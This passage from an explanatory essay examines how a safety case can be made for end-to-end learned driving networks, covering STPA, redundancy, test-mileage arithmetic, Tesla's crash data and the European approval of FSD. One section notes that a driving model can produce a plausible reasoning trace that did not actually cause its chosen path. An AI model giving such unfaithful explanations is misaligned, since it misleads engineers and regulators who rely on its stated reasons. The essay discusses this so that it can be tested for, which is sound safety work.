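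This shows that a developer can organise a safety case for an end-to-end system without dividing the network, but not that Wayve's car is safe. The tables list the kinds of document that a case would need and give no safety results, so every document, including the résumés, could be in order while the car still ran half-hidden stop signs. Chen and colleagues call their current qualitative measures insufficient for complex evidence and want numerical ones.

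System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts instead from what the car might do wrong. It treats a system as a control loop and looks for *unsafe control actions*, which are commands that are missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration. For the stop sign, one unsafe action is failing to command the brakes. An analyst can list that action for any car, whatever its internal design. Another informative annex to ISO/PAS 8800 includes an STPA example.

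*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to the development of an end-to-end system, from gathering scenarios to deployment. It applies the method to a Level 3 highway function and lists 14 representative unsafe actions. In one, training leaves the perception module poor at detecting small obstacles on the road. The possible causes are too few examples, bad labels, or a network design that can't pick out small moving objects. Each cause leads to a requirement, such as building a dedicated dataset. Another unsafe action, particularly relevant to joint training, is optimising the whole model for efficient cruising at the expense of safe merging.

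This is more useful to an engineer than a list of documents, since it connects a dangerous action to something that people can change. But Kou and colleagues did the analysis on paper, without testing a model or vehicle, and left quantitative methods to future work. They also considered only modular end-to-end systems, so the "black box" they describe decomposing was already divided into modules for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning. On a monolithic network, the analysis of data and training would still work, but the analysis of interactions between modules would not apply.

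### Whether the explanation caused the action

Engineers may be able to inspect a network that they can't divide. They can add an *auxiliary output*, an extra branch that shows what the network appears to have detected. ISO's draft also lists interpretable learned features and maps of a network's attention among possible safety measures for training.

An auxiliary output allows some useful measurements. Hawkins reports that his chosen sign detector met the required score of 0.90, on a measure combining missed, false and badly placed detections, until simulated haze reached 0.5 on the test's scale. The developers of an end-to-end system could run the same test on an auxiliary sign display. In Hawkins's car, the result bears directly on safety because the decision software uses the detector's output. If the display is only a side branch, a good score shows that the network's features contain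 information about the sign, but not that the planner uses it.

To find out what made the car stop, engineers have to change the planner's input and see how the planned path changes. They could remove the stop sign from the input and leave everything else the same. If the car still stops, it was probably responding to something else, such as the painted line or a car in front. Relying on the line might work at most junctions but fail at one where the paint has worn away.

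The same test would help show whether Wayve's planner relies on its safety map. If it does, changing the map should change the path. Shirouzu reports no such test.

Some driving models also give reasons in words, such as that the car is slowing for a half-hidden sign. A model can learn to produce a plausible *reasoning trace* of this kind and a good path without the path depending on the trace. The trace is still easy to trust because it resembles a person's account of a decision. If the model writes the trace after it has settled on the path, the trace can't have caused the path. If the trace comes first, engineers can delete it or replace it with a false one and see whether the path changes. A change would show that the trace had some influence, but the trace could still be incomplete. It may mention the sign and leave out the car in front.

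Explanations that fail such tests can still give engineers ideas while debugging, but they shouldn't count in a safety case as evidence that the car stopped because of the sign.

### Giving the safety goal to a second channel

A developer can also leave the network opaque and put the most demanding safety work elsewhere, as NVIDIA's two-stack design might allow. ISO 26262 lets engineers split an ASIL D requirement between independent elements at levels C and A, B and B, or D and QM. They write the last split as D(D) and QM(D), with the original level in brackets. This split is attractive for a learned driver because the network could take the QM share, while even an ASIL A or B share would impose requirements for software units that the network may not have.

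The second channel now has an ASIL D requirement and must meet the whole safety goal without relying on the network. It has to stop the car at every stop sign where the network fails to, with a failure rate low enough to support an ASIL D argument.

To do that, the channel has to detect the stop sign. Radar can detect a solid object ahead but can't read a sign. A stored map can list stop signs, but it won't include one that a road crew put up this morning. The channel will therefore probably need a camera and a learned sign detector, so a learned component again has to be assured, now at the highest ASIL. Salay and colleagues thought better training data alone was unlikely to make the error rate low enough at a high ASIL. They suggested using several recognisers with different models and training sets, or restricting the learned component to an "envelope" of known safe behaviours.

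Engineers could make the channel's job easier by changing the goal to avoiding collisions with crossing traffic. The channel would then not need to read signs, and radar or lidar could help. But towns often put stop signs where drivers can't see crossing traffic in time, and a building that blocks the driver's view will usually block the sensors' view too.

The other difficulty is that the network and the second channel may not fail independently. Suppose each misses one stop sign in 1,000. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same sign once in a million. If half of the network's misses come from low sun that also blinds the channel's camera, both miss at least one sign in 2,000. The second channel then cuts failures by at most half, rather than by a factor of 1,000. It is hard to see how a checker could avoid this on cars that have only cameras, such as Tesla's. Different software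 would help with some errors, but it could not detect a sign that no camera can see.

*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the redundancy into a network. Separate branches process the different sensors and feed a shared set of learned features, so that one branch can continue if another fails. This might make the car more robust when a camera breaks. It is much less convincing as ASIL decomposition, because the branches share everything after the point where they meet. The lidar data is also projected onto the camera's image, so a calibration error could put it in the wrong place. The concept is untested, and the paper leaves verifying independence to future work.

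A checker can also cause accidents. If it brakes whenever it suspects a stop sign, it will catch more of the network's mistakes, but it will also mistake more advertising boards for stop signs and brake for them. Hawkins warns that needless stops raise the risk of rear-end collisions and can provoke sudden overtaking. The checker therefore needs limits on both false alarms and missed signs, and adjusting its threshold to reduce one increases the other. Better sensors or a better detector can reduce both, but they make the checker, which is supposed to be simple, more like the system it checks.

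A QM label doesn't make the network harmless either. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) describe a hands-off driving feature meant for motorways. The perception software mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway, and the car offers the feature on a road the feature can't handle. They rate the event S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM under ISO 26262. Under ISO 21448, the same event needs further assessment because its severity and controllability ratings are both above zero.

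In that example, a driver is responsible for the car, and the QM rating comes from the hazard analysis rather than from ASIL decomposition. The argument applies at least as strongly to a network with a QM(D) share, because the network would do most of the driving. Its developers would still have to show under ISO 21448 that its mistakes, together with those of the channel that checks it, leave no unreasonable risk.

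## How much testing can show that a learned driver is safe

The rarer a car's failures have to be, the more driving it takes to show that the whole car is safe, and for serious crashes the amount soon becomes impractical.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a car's failures are independent and occur at a constant average rate of one every N hours. Its chance of driving T hours without failing is e^(−T/N). When T is three times N, that chance is about 5 percent. A test of 3N hours with no failures therefore gives 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below one failure every N hours.

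A test fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, drives 10,000 hours a day in total. To show a rate below one failure in 10,000 hours, the fleet needs 30,000 hours, or three days. To show a rate below one failure in 10 million hours, it needs 30 million hours, or a little over eight years. Carmakers ask for figures like the second. In *Autonomous decisions* (2024), Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz give 10 million hours as the target in Mobileye's work with carmakers, and they count a critical intervention by the driver as a failure.

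Eight years of testing is enough only if the fleet has no failures. After one failure, the requirement rises to about 4.7N hours, or 13 years for this fleet. Even if the cars fail at a tenth of the target rate, the fleet has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in the first eight years.

The calculation also assumes that the software never changes, that the test routes and weather match those customers will encounter, and that someone notices every failure. Developers who use it to set the length of an ISO 21448 endurance run have to justify these assumptions.

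Fatal crashes are rarer still. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) cites an estimate that, on a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million km, showing an improvement would take about 6.62 billion km of test driving. The same fleet, averaging 100 km/h, would need 18 years to cover that distance.

### Finding the rare cases

A developer also has to find and fix the failures, which can take longer than proving they are gone. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz imagine a car with 1,000 rare situations that it can't handle, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in any given hour. Together they cause one failure per million hours. To reach one failure per 10 million hours, the developer must fix 900 of them.

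A million customers each drive for an hour a day, so the fleet meets one of these situations on the first day. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz conclude that the work takes around three years. That is roughly right if the fleet keeps finding one situation a day, but the rate falls as the developer fixes them. With 500 left, the fleet meets one every two days on average, and with about 100 left, one every ten days. Finding all 900 would therefore take about 2,300 days, or 6.3 years. This much larger fleet would then need only 30 days to check the result.

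The time needed to find failures depends heavily on how they are distributed across situations. At the same total failure rate, the fleet would find nine of ten failure-causing situations in about 19 days, but would need 63 years to find 9,000 of 10,000. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz say nobody knows the real distribution, which could be better or worse than their example. They also generously assume that developers can fix each case the first time it appears without creating new ones.

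The essay says FSD 12.3.6 drove about 300 miles, or ten hours, between critical interventions, about a millionth of the target. That was a fair warning in May 2024, but the figure came from a public tracking website, and the software is now more than two years old.

### Tesla's newer crash figures

More recent evidence is based on collisions rather than interventions. Tesla compiled its *Article 39* dashboard to support its request for exemptions from European rules. The dashboard gives these rates of major collisions, such as those that set off an airbag, per million miles from January to October 2025. The manually driven Teslas in the table have active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

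| Road | FSD Supervised, North America | Manual Teslas, North America | Manual Teslas, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.117 |
| Arterial | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.252 |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.454 |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.619 |

In total, FSD cars had 382 major collisions in 1.9 billion miles, or one per 5 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, that is one in about 170,000 hours, far more than ten hours, but it counts only the crashes that neither the network nor the supervising driver prevented. If drivers were preventing 99 out of every 100, the network alone would crash about once in 1,700 hours. Nobody can calculate the network's unsupervised crash rate from these figures without knowing how often drivers step in to prevent a crash.

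Tesla acknowledges that its comparison with manual driving couldn't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, so drivers may use FSD where driving is easier. FSD's advantage in North America disappears on highways when the comparison is with manually driven Teslas in Europe, and on local roads it is too small to be statistically significant. Because the roads differ, FSD might still do better than human drivers in Europe, but the North American figures are weak evidence that it would.

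The dashboard is still an improvement on the safety claims Tesla earlier sent to regulators. 新浪科技 (Sina Tech) reports in *特斯拉被指夸大FSD安全数据,欧盟审批遇阻* (2026) that Reuters found those claims compared FSD crashes that set off airbags with all crashes by US vehicles, including minor scrapes.

Tesla's European test cars covered about a million miles with no collisions that it attributed to FSD. This is weak evidence that FSD is safer than manual driving. Manually driven Teslas in Europe have about 1.2 collisions per million miles, major and minor together, so a car that was no safer would have about a 30 percent chance of having no collisions over that distance. On local roads, emergency braking intervened slightly more often with FSD than with manual driving, though this comparison is based on only 37 such events.

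RDW reported in June that Dutch customers had since driven about 24 million km with no "relevant incidents". Manually driven Teslas in Europe would be expected to have about four major collisions over that distance, so none would be encouraging. But RDW doesn't define "relevant" and may exclude crashes it blames on someone else.

A low average crash rate would not be enough to show that a learned driver is safe. A car could crash less often than people do and still run one particular type of stop sign every time. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, therefore call a high mean time between failures (MTBF) necessary but not sufficient. They would also require the developer to eliminate unreasonable risks and be open about which risks it considers unreasonable.

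### What survives retraining

Tesla's dashboard presents FSD in 2025 as one system, although the company moved from version 13 to version 14 around October. Koopman doubts that safety data would carry over after a larger change, and told Yoshida that an end-to-end Waymo would be "a completely different vehicle".

Retraining within the same architecture is a smaller change, but it can still alter behaviour anywhere. If a developer with the 10,000-hour-a-day fleet releases a new network every month and restarts the count each time, it collects 300,000 hours per version. Even with no failures, that supports only the claim that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 hours.

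Developers can reply that past updates have made their cars safer. On urban collector roads, FSD's rate of major collisions fell from 0.67 per million miles in 2024 to 0.38 in 2025, a statistically significant drop. This is reasonable evidence that Tesla's updates have helped on average, but it doesn't show that the next one will. Highway collisions rose by 17 percent over the same period, though the data are compatible with anything from a 21 percent fall to a 75 percent rise.

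A sensible developer would rerun every known failure on the new network before releasing it. That can catch old mistakes that have returned, but not ones nobody has seen before. The mistake may also lie in the code that selects the training data. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz give the example of Tesla having to filter out recordings of human drivers rolling through stop signs. They suspect that bugs in such filters are harder to find than bugs in ordinary driving software.

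Regulators face the same problem with each update. RDW says that the American and European versions of FSD are not directly comparable, which weakens the case for using American crash data in Europe. It now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. But emails obtained by Reuters suggest that RDW examined the update process lightly. An RDW employee told Tesla that the authority did not want to "dive too deep in technical details" about over-the-air updates, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*.

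### Getting more from each test

Developers need fewer test miles if they have good reason to believe that their tests cover the driving that matters. OASISS, the framework for testing datasets from Wayve and the University of Warwick, first checks *completeness*. For example, the datasets for a car that will drive in London should include some snow, even if the car isn't designed for it, because it occasionally snows there. OASISS then checks *representativeness*, such as whether the share of rainy scenarios matches local rainfall. If a dataset falls short, the developer can still argue, with evidence, that the system is safe enough.

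OASISS works for a monolithic network because it examines the data rather than the design. It also addresses the assumption that test conditions match real ones. But a dataset can contain the right amount of rain while the car drives badly in it, and nobody can check for a type of situation that isn't on the list. The university therefore goes too far in stating that the framework will determine whether a system is safe enough.

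Simulation can supply rare situations cheaply. The simplest method replays a recorded drive and compares the network's planned path with what the human driver did. Guan and colleagues consider this comparison limited evidence of safe driving because it often doesn't measure whether the car avoids collisions or recovers from its own mistakes. A small steering error can put the car in a position that the training data rarely covered, where the network makes a bigger error. Testing for this requires a simulator that lets the network drive and generates new images as the car moves.

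Simulated images have to affect the network as real ones would. Ghalan and colleagues tried a mathematical model of fog that looked fairly similar to the fog in their simulator, but their steering network reacted far more strongly to it than to the simulator's fog. Engineers can test a modular car's planner without camera images by giving it a list of objects. An end-to-end network needs the images themselves, so the value of its simulated miles as evidence depends on the quality of those images.

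In autumn 2026, ISO published ISO/PAS 34506, a standard for qualifying simulators. It gives manufacturers and authorities a common way to examine a simulator's performance, development and use, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. Wayve contributed to the standard. Daniel Quirke, who leads the company's policy on automated vehicles, welcomed it but hoped it would develop "to cover the latest advances in simulation methods".

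### Proving what happens between tests

Ghalan and colleagues used formal verification to cover conditions that nobody had driven, even in simulation. They took a clear image and a foggy image from the same position in a simulator and blended them using one number, s, from 0 (clear) to 1 (full fog). They did the same for night and low sun. They then used a method called bound propagation to calculate, from the network's trained weights, limits that its steering could not exceed for any value of s.

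They also set a numerical limit for lane-keeping. At 20 miles an hour, a steering error of about 0.84 degrees lasting 1.85 seconds would carry the car across the 67 cm between it and the edge of its lane. The average steering error along the route had to stay below that angle, even if the strength s changed from one position to the next. Testing ten strengths at each of the 133 positions on one road would mean trying 10^133 combinations, but their calculation took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

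On a simulated highway, the verifier's results matched the test drives in every case. On a second road, the verifier rejected two cases that had passed their drives, because some pattern of changing fog or darkness could push the steering too far. It also showed that a network trained only on clear images drifted most at medium levels of fog and low sun, and checks only at full strength would have passed that network.

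The network left its lane on every lap, even though the laps used full-strength fog and low sun, where its calculated average error was within the limit. So the error at medium strength doesn't explain the failures, and the limit must leave out something about how the car drives.

Ghalan and colleagues also kept the networks tiny, at 5,152 to 101,888 artificial neurons, because larger ones need more computation. The highway networks took a single image of 84 by 28 pixels, whereas FSD uses eight high-resolution cameras. They controlled only the steering, at constant speed, and never had to handle an intersection, so the method can't yet show whether a car will obey a stop sign. So far it has proved only a narrow property of very simple driving networks, though it could become useful evidence for a safety case.

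### What standards bodies and regulators have accepted

China's standards authority has approved work on a new international standard for automotive AI safety, which Chinese and American experts will lead jointly. In CRI's *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), Li Bo, a senior researcher at China's automotive standards institute, gives a limit of one incident per 10,000 operating hours. Engineers would divide this allowance among the AI subsystems in different scenarios.

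The report, from a Chinese state broadcaster, does not mention ISO or define an incident. If an incident means a major collision, the limit is very lax, since manually driven Teslas in Europe have one about every 117,000 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour. If any dangerous mistake counts, the limit could be demanding. The test fleet could check the overall limit in three days, but checking a smaller limit for one type of failure would take longer. If missed stop signs were allotted 1 percent of the total, or one per million hours, the fleet would need 300 days. Engineers could not divide the total among subsystems in a monolithic network, which has none, but they could still divide it by scenario.

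China has also issued a mandatory national standard for cars at Levels 3 and 4, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Manufacturers must carry out simulation, field and road tests and maintain safety processes throughout the product's life, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The article doesn't mention ISO conformity. The standard doesn't cover supervised Level 2 systems such as the current consumer version of FSD.

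The Dutch approval of FSD Supervised relied heavily on driving evidence. Electrek (2026) lists 1.6 million km on European roads, more than 13,000 customer ride-alongs and over 4,500 test-track scenarios, along with documents on more than 400 requirements. RDW's own testing took over 3,000 hours. Even with no failures, 3,000 hours would support only a failure rate below one per 1,000 hours, so the approval has to depend on the driver's supervision. In April, RDW called the system safer than other driver-assistance systems because it monitors the driver strictly, but by June it was calling the system "at least as safe".

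Neither explanation mentions an ISO standard. The 400 requirements may have covered conformity to one, but outsiders can't check because RDW has kept the assessment confidential at Tesla's request (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). Tesla argued that its network is "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". It asked for five exemptions, including one that would let the car exceed the speed limit to match traffic.

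On 3 November 2026, RDW approved Tesla's request to let its system exceed the speed limit by at most 10 percent, down from 50 percent, according to Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. On a road with a 50 km/h limit, the system's maximum speed falls from 75 to 55 km/h. RDW can check that the system stays below this maximum without examining the network's internals.

Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia accepted the Dutch certificate without doing their own tests, according to Popa. In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, has asked RDW whether anyone tested FSD outside the Netherlands during the approval process and how RDW knows it is equally safe elsewhere. By late November, Italy's endorsement had brought the total to 12 of the 27 member states, as Prior (2026) reports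 in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*. EU-wide approval needs 15 states with 65 percent of the population. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), a vote could come on 15 December under the system's new name, Tesla Assisted Driving.

The United States lets manufacturers certify their own cars, and the authorities check the cars afterwards. In September, Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked federal regulators what they would do about Tesla drivers who sleep while using FSD. NBC News had found 43 videos of owners asleep or distracted, and some owners use sunglasses or photographs to get around the cabin camera. The videos can't show how common this is, but they also matter for the Dutch approval because its safety argument depends on an attentive driver.

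Wayve does not appear to have published comparable crash figures, and there is no public approval decision on its AI Driver to compare with RDW's. If Wayve seeks approval for driving without supervision, UN Regulation 185 will require a combination of simulation, track tests and road tests, with proof that the test environments are credible. ISO/PAS 34506 can support that proof but doesn't replace the regulation's requirements.
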